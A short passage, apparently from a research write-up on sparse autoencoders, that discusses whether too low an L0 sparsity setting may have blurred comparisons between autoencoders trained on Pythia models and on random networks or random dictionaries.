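Too low an L0 might also have affected the comparison with untrained networks. Heap and colleagues mostly allowed 32 active entries per token. If Pythia models need many more, SAEs on the trained models may have learned mixed features, and SAEs with a more suitable L0 might have differed more clearly from those trained on random networks. Too low an L0 is less likely to explain the results for random dictionaries, because Korznikov and colleagues found small differences in probing at every L0 they tried, from 80 to 320.
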